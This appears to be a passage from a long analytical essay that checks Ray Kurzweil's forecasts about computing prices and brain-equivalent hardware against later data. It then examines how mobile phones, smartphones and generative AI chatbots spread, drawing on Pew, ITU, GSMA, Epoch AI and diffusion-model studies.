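A commenter who had designed chips used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing at different dates to check whether improvement was accelerating. The first hundredfold improvement he looked at took six years, from 1997 to 2003. The next two took nine and eleven years, the last ending with the RX 7600. The corresponding doubling times are 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. AI Impacts considers an earlier version of the list dubious because many entries lack support, but the list's trend agrees with the graphics-card studies.

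A new technology could still restore the old pace. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over from flat chips in the 2010s, well before flat chips reached their limits. Chipmakers now stack some components, but all the chips in Epoch AI's data are still integrated circuits. Until a successor is on sale, the curve gives no indication of when it will come.

### How much computing is a brain?

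Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2009 interview he rounded this to 10¹⁶.

Each factor is debatable, especially the last. A commenter on the 2023 blog post argued that the estimate should be at least ten times lower, because a synapse effectively performs fewer than 10 calculations per second, or because the proper unit is a group of synapses or a whole neuron. Hans Moravec (1998), in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, compared the retina with computer programs that do similar image processing, scaled the result up to the size of the brain, and got about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed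 several methods, including counting what neurons and synapses do, which gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software.

Kurzweil has argued that such disagreements hardly matter, because an error of several powers of ten moves the date by only a few years. That conclusion depends on the growth rate he assumes. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ corresponds to 13 years of growth if computing power doubles every year, but 33 years if it doubles every 2.46 years.

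The dates below start from the RTX 4090's 8-bit speed in 2023, about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000, and assume that this figure doubles every 2.46 years. The two earliest rows use cards that were already on sale.

| Operations per second for one brain | Who gives the figure | When $1,000 of graphics card reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end | 2017 or earlier |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | 2023 or earlier |
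| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | about 2026 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2009 | about 2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end | about 2042 |

Depending on the estimate, a good gaming computer has had the brain's computing power for years or will not have it for another decade and a half. The 8-bit figures are optimistic, since they are peak speeds and nobody knows how much precision a simulated synapse would need. They also leave out memory. Kurzweil's estimate implies 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up 100,000 gigabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card.

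### From hardware to AI

In 2001 Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and devoted much of his essay to software. His plan was to scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its methods. In 2009 he said that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers had already modelled about 20 regions. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of his 2005 book, the weak point is that Kurzweil expects understanding of the brain to grow fast but never measures how fast, so the argument doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

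Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen objected for the same reason. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes his view that the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. He thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail even by 2045.

Progress since then has come mainly from the last of Allen's options. Developers trained large neural networks, whose designs owe little to brain scans, on text and other data. Kurzweil and Allen had argued mostly about the pace of neuroscience, which mattered much less than either supposed. Kurzweil's broader expectation, that somebody would find suitable software once computing was cheap enough, was more accurate than his account of how they would find it.

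In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach the capacity of a brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010. China's Tianhe-2 had passed that speed by 2013, so his date was at most about three years too early. But no machine had human-level intelligence in 2013, so if his estimate of the brain's capacity was right, the necessary hardware existed but the methods for using it did not.

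His figure for the brain also covers only the speed needed to run a mind. A developer first has to train the model, and the computing this takes is measured as a total, not a speed. Kurzweil said in 2009 that an artificial brain would need an education, just as a human one does, but he did not include this step in the price.

A $1,000 computer may be able to run a human-level model long before anyone could train one on it, so the computing needed for training limits who can build such a model. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the largest known AI data centre had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second per chip, the total is 3 × 10²¹ operations per second, or 300,000 brains by Kurzweil's 2009 figure. A single machine with the speed of one brain would need about 82,000 years to do what the centre could do in 100 days at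 full speed.

Developers can therefore spend more instead of waiting for computing to become cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. If both rates apply, cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the growth, measured in doublings. The remaining factor of about 3.4 a year comes mostly from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

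A forecast based on how much computing $1,000 buys leaves out growth in total spending. Large spending can produce an AI capability many years before the price trend alone would, although spending can't keep growing several-fold a year for long.

### Hardware times software

Kurzweil responds to the shortfall in hardware by arguing that hardware accounts for only part of the gain. In a March 2025 talk, included in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said that computing per dollar had improved 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. He added that better software multiplies this improvement, sometimes making the overall gain millions of times larger.

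The 75-quadrillion-fold gain in hardware is 56 doublings over 86 years, or an average of one every 1.5 years. So by Kurzweil's own count, the long-run doubling time has been close to the 1.4 years in his MIT comparison and much longer than the ten months he forecast in 2008.

Kurzweil is right that software adds a great deal. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model at different times. For frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Doubling every ten months, as Kurzweil predicted for computing, is a factor of only 2.3 a year, so by this measure AI has recently been getting cheaper faster than he predicted computing would.

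Chips account for perhaps a factor of 1.5 of that annual decline, if Epoch AI's rate applies. The remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7 comes from better algorithms and competition between providers. If it lasted, it would make up the 19,000-fold hardware shortfall in five to eight years, but it may not last, since providers can only cut their profit margins so far. Epoch AI's figures for a related quantity imply a smaller factor of about 1.8, because the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the 8-bit speed of the installed chips grew 2.6-fold. Some of that factor could come from chip improvements that 8-bit speed doesn't capture, such as faster memory.

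In the 2008 article, Kurzweil predicted a billionfold increase "in capability (for the same cost)", which could include gains from software. In the interview a year later, he said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold and that "we'll do it again in the next 25years". That version of the forecast is about hardware and is far behind schedule.

Counting software improves the forecast's score but also weakens the argument. Kurzweil's method was appealing because anyone could read the date off a long, smooth record of prices. No comparable record exists for software. Its gains differ between tasks, and a better way to train language models doesn't improve a weather simulation. A forecast that depends on software progress needs evidence other than the price of computing to show how fast that progress will be.

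### The 2019 and 2029 claims in late 2026

Kurzweil's claim about 2019 was wrong as stated. AI Impacts found that the lowest launch price on record at the start of 2020 was $0.03 per billion 32-bit operations per second, for a card released in 2017. It offered $20 to anyone who could find a cheaper one, and nobody claimed the money. At that price, $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, some 300 times less than the claimed 10¹⁶. Even if lower precision had made the card 16 times faster, the result would have been almost 20 times too low.

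The forecast was still wrong at the end of 2025, when $1,000 spent on average data-centre chips bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, roughly one fifty-seventh of Kurzweil's figure. Even if a synapse's calculation needed only one bit, and chips ran proportionally faster at that precision, $1,000 would have bought only a seventh of the computing power he estimated for a brain. With a low enough estimate for the brain, a $1,000 machine would match it, but Kurzweil's claim about the machine's speed would still be wrong.

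His defence of earlier predictions suggests how he might argue the point. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the journalist John Rennie examined the forecasts for 2009 that Kurzweil had published ten years before. Kurzweil counted 89 of 108 as entirely correct. When a blogger questioned seven of the forecasts, Kurzweil defended his claim that three-dimensional chips would be common by saying that many if not most chips already used vertical stacking. Rennie cited a market survey's projection that such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and about 6% of the rest of the chip market. He concluded that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they were close to unfalsifiable.

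The 2029 claim is still open and has the same problem, because Kurzweil has stated it in versions of very different difficulty. In 2009 he proposed the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the rules of the annual competition, which a machine could pass by fooling the judges 30% of the time, were too easy, and he wanted a longer and stricter test. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a much stronger version, that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". In an interview from October 2024, he said that the AI of 2029 would equal or surpass the best human at each thing, a standard that a machine could fall far short of and still win him the bet.

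Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much more plausible than it once did. By his account, several hundred experts discussed it at a Stanford conference in 2000, and about 80% agreed that human-level AI would come but expected it to take a hundred years. In 2025 he noted that some people expected it before 2029. He deserves credit for holding to an early date when few others did. The forecast's greater plausibility is weaker evidence for his method, since hardware improved far more slowly than he assumed, and developers made up the difference with larger budgets and better algorithms.

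If human-level AI arrives in 2029, most people will probably not run it on their own $1,000 machine. If speed per dollar keeps doubling every 2.46 years, $1,000 worth of graphics cards will by then perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, a fifth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. In his 2025 talk, Kurzweil described a different route to wide availability, saying that for a small subscription fee everyone can now use the internet to access systems as capable as those once reserved for governments.

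## How mobile phones and smartphones spread

The route Kurzweil described, an online subscription open to anyone, requires a device and a connection. For most people, the device is a phone. In rich countries, mobile phones went from a luxury to near-universal ownership within about three decades, and their spread is unusually well documented.

Martin Cooper, a Motorola engineer, made the first public call from a handheld mobile phone in 1973. Motorola's first commercial handset, the DynaTAC 8000X, came out in 1983 for $3,995 and allowed about half an hour of talking. The release lag was about ten years, much of it taken up by regulators' decisions about radio spectrum and licences.

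### When most people had one

The longest consistent series on mobile phone ownership comes from surveys of American adults. *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) lists results starting in October 2002, when 62% owned a mobile phone. Ownership first reached 91% in May 2013 and is now 98%. Subscription data suggest that ownership passed 50% around 2000 or 2001. The industry association CTIA counted about 109 million US subscriptions at the end of 2000, when the country had roughly 210 million adults.

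Smartphones took much less time, at least counting from the release of Apple's iPhone in June 2007. Pew Research Center found that 35% of adults had a smartphone in May 2011, 51% in January 2013 and 90% in 2023. The share has been 91% for the last three years. The date when smartphone owners became a majority is uncertain, because a survey four weeks before the 51% result found 45%. Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and mail between its 2021 and 2023 surveys, which may account for some of the rise from 85% to 90%.

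World figures are less precise. Mobile subscriptions passed 50 for every 100 people around 2008, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Many people held two SIM cards, so majority ownership came somewhat later. ITU's *More than three-quarters of the world’s population own a mobile phone* (2023) puts ownership at 78% of people aged 10 and over, and ITU (2026) puts it at 84%. Smartphone owners became a majority of the world's population in 2022 or 2023, a milestone announced by GSMA (2023), the trade association of mobile operators.

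| Milestone | Date | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Half of US adults own a mobile phone | about 2000–2001 | 17–18 years from 1983 |
| 90% of US adults own a mobile phone | about 2013 | 30 years from 1983 |
| Half of US adults own a smartphone | about January 2013 | 5.5 years from the iPhone |
| 90% of US adults own a smartphone | 2023 | 16 years from the iPhone |
| Half of the world's people own a smartphone | 2022 or 2023 | 15–16 years from the iPhone |

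The world reached majority smartphone ownership about ten years after the United States. Ownership still varies within the United States, though much less than it once did. Smartphones are owned by 79% of adults over 65, compared with 97% of those under 30, and by 80% of adults in households with an income below $30,000.

### Ownership, coverage and use

Owning a phone, living within reach of a network and using the internet are separate things, and their rates differ widely. ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, the oldest kind that handles the web tolerably. Only 76% use the internet, and two billion people were still offline in 2026.

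ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) reports that some people use the internet without owning a mobile phone, such as children who go online with a parent's phone. Other people own a phone but don't go online with it, because it is a basic model or their subscription covers only calls. In 2023, the share of people who owned a phone was 11 percentage points higher than the share who used the internet, and the gap was shrinking in every region.

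GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) divides people without mobile internet into a coverage gap, those who live outside any mobile broadband network, and a usage gap, those who live inside one but don't use it:

| End of year | Use mobile internet on their own device | Usage gap | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| 2017 | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| 2020 | 51% | 43% | 6% |
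| 2022 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| 2024 | 58% | 38% | 4% |

Mobile operators' networks now cover nearly everyone. They already reached 81% of the world's population in 2015, but ten years later only 59% were using mobile internet on a device of their own. A technology can therefore reach almost everyone while about two-fifths of those people do not use it.

GSMA and ITU disagree about how many people are offline, mostly because they count different things. GSMA (2026) estimates that 3.4 billion people don't use mobile internet. That includes about 650 million who go online only with a shared or borrowed device, according to Newsbeast's *Mobile internet* (2026), a Greek press report on the same study. Excluding them leaves about 2.75 billion. The remaining difference from ITU's 2 billion presumably comes from people who use a fixed line or a slow 2G connection, and from differences in the estimates.

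Those estimates are often revised substantially. ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) raised the number of people online in 2024 from 5.5 to 5.8 billion, a revision larger than the 240 million new users it reported for all of 2025. ITU's figure for internet use in low-income countries was 23% in that edition and 32% in the next, too large a rise to be mainly one year's growth. GSMA has revised its figures downward. In 2023 it said that 57% of the world used mobile internet, but its 2025 edition gives 55% for 2022 and 56% for 2023. A forecast of when usage will reach a given share can therefore be off by a year or two just because past figures are later revised.

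Price is the main obstacle for people in the usage gap. GSMA reports that at the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-capable handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Before memory prices rose in 2026, it estimated that a $30 smartphone would have been affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people. Data is a smaller burden in most places. The median price of a mobile data plan is 1.2% of income per head worldwide, but 6.1% in the least developed countries.

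A lack of devices explains only part of the usage gap. Seventy percent of the people in the gap have no device of their own, but many of them are children. Among adults who don't use mobile internet, only about one in three lacks a device, according to Newsbeast. GSMA's surveys suggest that reading ability and digital skills are the next obstacles after cost.

### The S-curve and the Bass model

Phone ownership has followed the usual S-curve. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, proposed an explanation for this shape in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). In his model, a few people adopt a product because of advertising or their own curiosity, and the rest imitate those who already have it.

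Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. Someone who has not yet adopted does so at a rate of p, the coefficient of innovation, plus q times F, where q is the coefficient of imitation. The share still to adopt is 1 − F, so

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Starting from F = 0, the solution is

$$F(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-(p+q)t}}{1 + \frac{q}{p}\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

The share of the whole population that has adopted is F multiplied by the ceiling M, the share who will ever adopt. Adoption grows slowly at first because there are few adopters to imitate, and it slows again near the end because most of the people who will ever adopt have already done so.

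For American smartphones, if the curve starts in mid-2007 and M is 92%, just above the level where ownership has settled, fitting it to the 2011 and 2019 survey results gives p = 0.088 and q = 0.185 per year. In May 2011, 35% of adults had a smartphone, so F was 35/92, or 0.38. The adoption rate among the 57% of adults still expected to get one was 0.088 + 0.185 × 0.38, or about 16% a year, which adds 9 percentage points a year. Ownership in the surveys rose roughly 8 points a year between then and the start of 2013. The same curve gives 71% for mid-2016 and 90% for 2026, both close to what Pew found.

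This fit uses the answer, however, since it takes the ceiling from the present. A forecaster at the start of 2013 would have known only that ownership had gone from 35% to about 48% (surveys around then ranged from 45% to 51%). Several very different curves pass through those points:

| Assumed ceiling M | p | q | Start of 2013 | Mid-2016 | Mid-2026 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.085 | 0.535 | 48% | 58% | 60% | never |
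| 92% | 0.088 | 0.185 | 49% | 71% | 90% | 2025 |
| 100% | 0.089 | 0.121 | 48% | 70% | 96% | 2022 |
| Actual, Pew | | | 45–51% | 70–72% | 91% | 2023 |

In early 2012 all three curves were at about 42%, within half a point of one another, so that year's extra surveys could not have been used to distinguish between them. Half of American adults already owned a smartphone, and the data were still consistent with growth being nearly over.

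Earlier data are even less informative. Written for the number of owners N = MF, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = pM + (q - p)N - \frac{q}{M}N^2$$

While N is small, the last term hardly matters, so the data determine the product pM and the difference q − p, but not the ceiling M. M can be estimated only once the growth curve starts to bend, and by then much of the spread is over.

The start date is just as uncertain, since smartphones such as the BlackBerry were on sale well before the iPhone. With a mid-2002 start, p falls to about 0.012 and q rises to about 0.30, and the curve fits the surveys nearly as well. The first fit makes independent buyers seven times as important as this one does, so neither fit is strong evidence about human psychology.

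A rival explanation for the S-shape involves no imitation. Suppose that each person buys a phone once its price falls below some share of their income. Most people have incomes between the extremes of rich and poor, so a steadily falling price produces slow adoption, then a rush, then a slow tail. Both mechanisms probably contributed to the spread of phones. The distinction matters for forecasts because adoption driven by price stops when the price stops falling, while imitation continues by itself. GSMA's figures on handset costs suggest that the remaining growth is mostly driven by price, at least in poor countries.

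### Chips, handsets and networks

A phone bought today has little in common with one from 2007. Its parts have been reinvented many times since, at quite different speeds.

| What changes | Usual cycle | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor in new flagship phones | one year | makers compete for each season's buyers, and chip factories bring in a new process every two or three years |
| The phone in someone's pocket | about three to four years in rich countries | worn batteries, breakage, the end of software updates, price |
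| Network generation | about ten years | international standards, spectrum licences, the cost of re-equipping masts |

The first commercial 2G networks opened in 1991, 3G in 2001, 4G in 2009 and 5G in 2019. Phone makers can't bring a generation forward on their own, because governments have to agree on frequencies and assign them, engineers from competing companies have to settle a common standard, and operators want to earn back their last investment before they start on the next. Old generations also stay in use after new ones arrive. US operators didn't switch off 3G until 2022, and GSMA reported a year later that 69% of the smartphones people used for mobile internet in Sub-Saharan Africa could connect to nothing faster than 3G.

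5G shows how the stages follow one another. The ITU estimated that in 2025, six years after launch, 5G covered 55% of the world's population and accounted for about a third of mobile broadband subscriptions. Global coverage has since risen to 59%, but coverage in low-income countries has stayed at 4%.

New chips therefore spread only as fast as people replace their phones, however often makers release them. Suppose everyone keeps a phone for four years and replacements are spread evenly over time. A feature included in every new phone from the first day would then reach half of all phones in use after two years. But new features usually start in expensive models. If a feature's share of sales rises steadily from zero to 100% over five years, half of the phones in use have it after 4.5 years. People now keep their phones longer than they did in the early 2010s, which lengthens both times.

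This delay holds back local models that need a recent processor and a lot of memory, but hardly affects chatbots that run in a data centre.

### Two centuries of adoption

Phones are just one example of a technology, and they spread quickly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

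Comin and Hobijn's "adoption lag" differs from the one used so far. It runs from a technology's invention anywhere to its first use in a given country, so a country can have a short lag even if almost nobody there owns the technology. Many countries have no record of that first use, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the later growth curve. Their data measure how much of a technology a country uses, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the number of its telephones. In their model, use climbs steeply after a technology arrives, then bends towards a path that depends on the country's income. Starting late shifts this curve to the right, while using the technology less intensively shifts it down. Because the curve bends, they can distinguish these two effects after allowing for income. They left out cases where a country's data gave an implausible or very imprecise date.

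Adoption times varied widely around this average. Steam and motor ships took more than a century to reach the typical country, mobile phones and personal computers took roughly a decade and a half, and the internet took less than a decade. Across all 15 technologies, one invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years sooner after its invention. Comin and Hobijn found that this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, so it began long before digital technology.

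Part of the trend toward shorter lags may come from when the data end. The internet is dated to 1983 and the records stop in the early 2000s, too early to include countries that would adopt it after a lag of 45 years. The trend also can't continue in a straight line, because extending it from the mobile phone, invented in 1973 with a lag of 15 years, gives a lag of minus four years for a technology invented in 2017. The sample includes only technologies that succeeded, so it can't show how often new ones fail to spread.

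*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), a later study by Comin and Martí Mestieri, finds that the lag between rich and poor countries in first using a technology has shrunk over two centuries, but the gap in how intensively they use it once they have it has widened. GSMA's figures for Africa fit that pattern. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026) reports that networks cover 92% of Africans, while 28% use mobile internet on their own device.

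### Is adoption speeding up?

Popular charts meant to show that adoption is accelerating usually compare how many years each technology took to reach a given share of Americans. The landline telephone took about 70 years from its invention to reach half of US households. The mobile phone took 17 or 18 years from its first sale to reach half of adults, and the smartphone took 5.5 years from the first iPhone.

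The last number depends almost entirely on the starting date. BellSouth began selling the IBM Simon, a touchscreen phone with email and a calendar, in 1994. Counted from then, the smartphone took more than 18 years to reach half of American adults, at least as long as the mobile phone took. Michael DeGusta's *Are Smart Phones Spreading Faster than Any Technology in Human History?* (MIT Technology Review, 2012) starts in 2002, when BlackBerry and Palm phones came on the market, which makes it about 11 years. Each date is defensible. The Simon was the first smartphone, and the iPhone was the first that most people wanted. But the telephone's 70 years are counted from its invention, so a chart that starts the smartphone at the iPhone measures the two differently.

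One can avoid the problem by starting the clock at 10% of the public instead of at an invention.

| Technology in the United States | About 10% | About 50% | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, share of households | 1950 | 1953–54 | about 4 |
| Smartphone, share of adults | 2007–2008 (from the fitted curves) | January 2013 | about 4.5 to 6 |
| Mobile phone, subscriptions per adult or per person | 1994–95 | 2000–2003 | about 6 to 8 |

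By this measure, smartphones spread somewhat faster than mobile phones had, but television spread as fast as either half a century earlier. Households and individuals are not quite comparable, since one television served a family. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with steadily accelerating adoption.

Much of what television and the smartphone needed already existed when they arrived. American homes of 1950 had electricity, and broadcasters had run radio stations for decades. A smartphone buyer in 2008 already had a phone contract, a network and a shop that sold handsets, often at a discount that the operator recovered through the monthly bill. Early mobile phones had none of this and were of little use until operators built a network of masts. Landlines faced an even greater obstacle, because someone had to run a wire to every house.

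The claim that technologies are spreading faster is partly right. New technologies reach poor countries sooner than steamships and railways did, and this holds for more than one choice of start date. Within a rich country, the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that speed depends on how much still has to be built and how much buyers have to pay. Chatbots are an extreme case because they needed neither a new device nor a new network.

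### Forecasts that failed

The best-known failed forecast about mobile phones is attributed to the consultancy McKinsey. As the story goes, AT&T asked McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000. The consultants considered the heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and high prices, and answered about 900,000. In the version usually told today, the forecast was for the United States.

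The forecast is thinly documented. Most retellings go back to *Cutting the Cord*, an article in The Economist from October 1999, which appeared well over a decade after the forecast and cites no document. The study itself doesn't seem to be public. The Economist also wrote that the number referred to phones worldwide, so the scope changed at some point. It added that the forecast persuaded AT&T to leave the market, which is too simple at best. When AT&T broke up in 1984, the settlement with the government gave its mobile business to the new regional companies. AT&T returned to the market in 1994 by buying McCaw Cellular for more than $11 billion.

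If the forecast of 900,000 subscriptions for 2000 is genuine, it was far too low. By CTIA's count, the United States alone passed that number in 1987. The US total for 2000 was about 120 times the forecast, and the world total, about 740 million, was about 800 times the forecast. The reasoning in the story is believable, since a phone that cost $3,995 and ran for half an hour might well have attracted only a million or so customers. The mistake would have been to assume that phones in 2000 would be like those of 1983. In terms of the Bass model, the forecaster would have based the maximum number of customers on the first year's price.

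A better-documented underestimate, of a single brand, came from Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer. In April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, he told USA Today that it had no chance of winning a significant market share, and guessed it would get 2% or 3%. He thought $500 was too much for a phone, but operators soon began to subsidise the iPhone.

Iridium, a satellite phone company that Motorola founded and backed, made the opposite error and forecast far too many customers. Its planners began in the late 1980s, when ordinary mobile networks covered few places, and they expected business travellers to pay well for a phone that worked anywhere on Earth. The system cost about $5 billion and opened in November 1998, with a handset that cost around $3,000 and didn't work reliably indoors. The company had counted on hundreds of thousands of customers within about a year,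 but it had around 20,000 when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1999. Like McKinsey in the story, Iridium's planners underestimated how fast ordinary mobile phones would get cheaper and their networks would grow, but because those phones competed with Iridium's, the mistake made their forecast too high.

European operators overestimated how quickly people would take up mobile internet. In 2000 they paid the British government £22.5 billion for 3G licences and the German government about €50 billion, prices that made sense only if customers would soon pay a lot for mobile data. Most customers saw little use for it until smartphones with good browsers and apps arrived seven or eight years later. The operators were right that people would eventually want the internet on their phones, but this helped them little because they had to pay interest while they waited for demand to grow.

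Simple extrapolation also fails. Between 2015 and 2017, the share of the world using mobile internet rose by 5 percentage points a year. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached 83% at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 59%. The growth had come from people who could afford a smartphone once a network reached them, and much of that group was already online by 2017.

GSMA now estimates that, on recent trends, the usage gap in Sub-Saharan Africa will take more than 30 years to close. Use there rose by only one percentage point in 2024. In Southeast Asia it rose from 59% to 65% in the same year, so a region's pace can be far from the world average. Any change in Sub-Saharan Africa's pace will depend a good deal on whether someone can sell a smartphone there for $30.

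## How chatbots spread on devices people already owned

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 as a free website, and anyone whose phone or computer could load the page could use it that day. The model ran in data centres, so its answers were the same on an old phone as on a new one. Most of the world already had phones and networks, so the adoption lag for chatbots excludes the slowest steps in the spread of phones, which were building the networks and getting handsets to people.

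Improved models reach users in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, customers who paid for Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, moved almost entirely to each new version within two months. Free software updates spread at a similar pace, while new phone hardware takes years. Apple's iOS 18 took about five weeks to reach half of eligible iPhones and five months to reach 70%.

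*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares the adoption of chatbots with that of dial-up internet. People who wanted dial-up in the 1990s first waited for PCs to get cheaper, and meanwhile learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. Chatbots run on devices people already own, so people have to decide whether to use a new capability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that removing the wait sped up adoption slightly but made it feel dramatically faster.

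### Counting ChatGPT's users

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users within two months, counts people who used it at least once in a month. OpenAI's later announcements count weekly users, who used it at least once in seven days. In the table, the figures for December 2024 and April 2025 come from press reports that Epoch AI collected, and the later ones come from OpenAI.

| Date | Users | Counted over |
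|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 million | a month |
| November 2023 | 100 million | a week |
| December 2024 | 350 million | a week |
| April 2025 | 500 million | a week |
| October 2025 | 800 million | a week |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | a week |

From November 2023 to October 2025, the number of weekly ChatGPT users doubled about every eight months. It then grew by half in eleven months, a pace that would double it in about 19 months. The latest count equals roughly a fifth of the 6.3 billion people who use the internet. Outsiders can't check this count, and it may include people twice if they have separate work and private accounts. It also leaves out people who use only a rival such as Google's Gemini.

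Epoch AI treats ChatGPT's first two months as evidence that AI is spreading faster than almost any earlier product. Narayanan and Kapoor call the popular chart of this growth misleading, because most of the other products in it faced obstacles to early growth that ChatGPT did not. Instagram and Facebook were of little use until a user's friends had joined, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged for a subscription. They also argue that the first 100 million users were mostly curious people reacting to the publicity, and that two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work around a chatbot. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, grew at least as fast at first but then disappointed.

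These objections are strong against the chart but weaker against the later numbers. Curiosity about a new website doesn't explain why more than a billion people used it in a given week almost four years later.

### Generative AI, the PC and the internet at the same age

Company user counts give little information about who uses a product or why. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) instead added questions about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content on request, to the Real-Time Population Survey. Each round of this online survey covers about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the US population.

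The wording of Bick and colleagues' survey makes it useful for comparing generative AI use with earlier computer use. In 1984 the US government asked workers in its Current Population Survey whether they directly used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then asked about use outside work. People who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, so the economists checked their results against a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, and Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year.

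They dated each technology from its first mass-market product:

| Technology | Start date | Years since start | Adults using it | Workers using it for their job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 2 | 39% | 27% |
| Personal computer | 1981, IBM PC | 3 | about 20% | 25% |
| Internet | 1995, opening to commercial traffic | 2 | about 20% | – |
| Internet | 1995, opening to commercial traffic | 7 | about 60% | – |

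At work, generative AI spread about as fast as the PC had. But outside work, 34% of adults used generative AI, while only 5% had used a computer at home in 1984. Bick and colleagues attribute this difference partly to cost. A home computer was expensive, while a chatbot was free and required no technical skill.

The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* revises the estimates for late 2024 upward, putting overall use at 45% and describing adoption at work as faster than the PC's rather than equal to it. The comparison at work was close enough for a revision to change the result, but generative AI's lead outside work is much too large for that. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that the share of adults using generative AI reached 54.6%, up ten percentage points in a year.

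The comparison depends on the start dates chosen, as it did for smartphones. Bick and colleagues note that three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers. Epoch AI considers an earlier start for generative AI as well, the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020. Generative AI would then be more than four years old in late 2024 and roughly level with the internet, which had reached about 40% of Americans at that age if its use rose evenly between the second and seventh years. By 2025 generative AI would be ahead again, with about 55% against the internet's 45% at the same age. The 2020 date is the least favorable reasonable start for generative AI, since few people had access to GPT-3 in its first year.

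Measuring adoption from 10% of the public, as for televisions and phones, removes most of the problem. Generative AI went from almost no users to more than half of working-age adults within three years of ChatGPT's release, so going from 10% to 50% took less than three years. Television took about four years, and smartphones took 4.5 to 6. But the standard for adoption is also lower for chatbots, because a household had to buy a television, whereas someone who occasionally asks a free chatbot a question can truthfully say they use it.

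### Widespread but shallow use

Among the workers who used generative AI for their job in late 2024, about a third had used it every workday of the previous week, and one in seven had not used it at all that week. On the days they used it, a fifth spent less than 15 minutes on it. Bick and colleagues combined such answers to estimate that 1% to 5% of all working hours in late 2024 involved generative AI.

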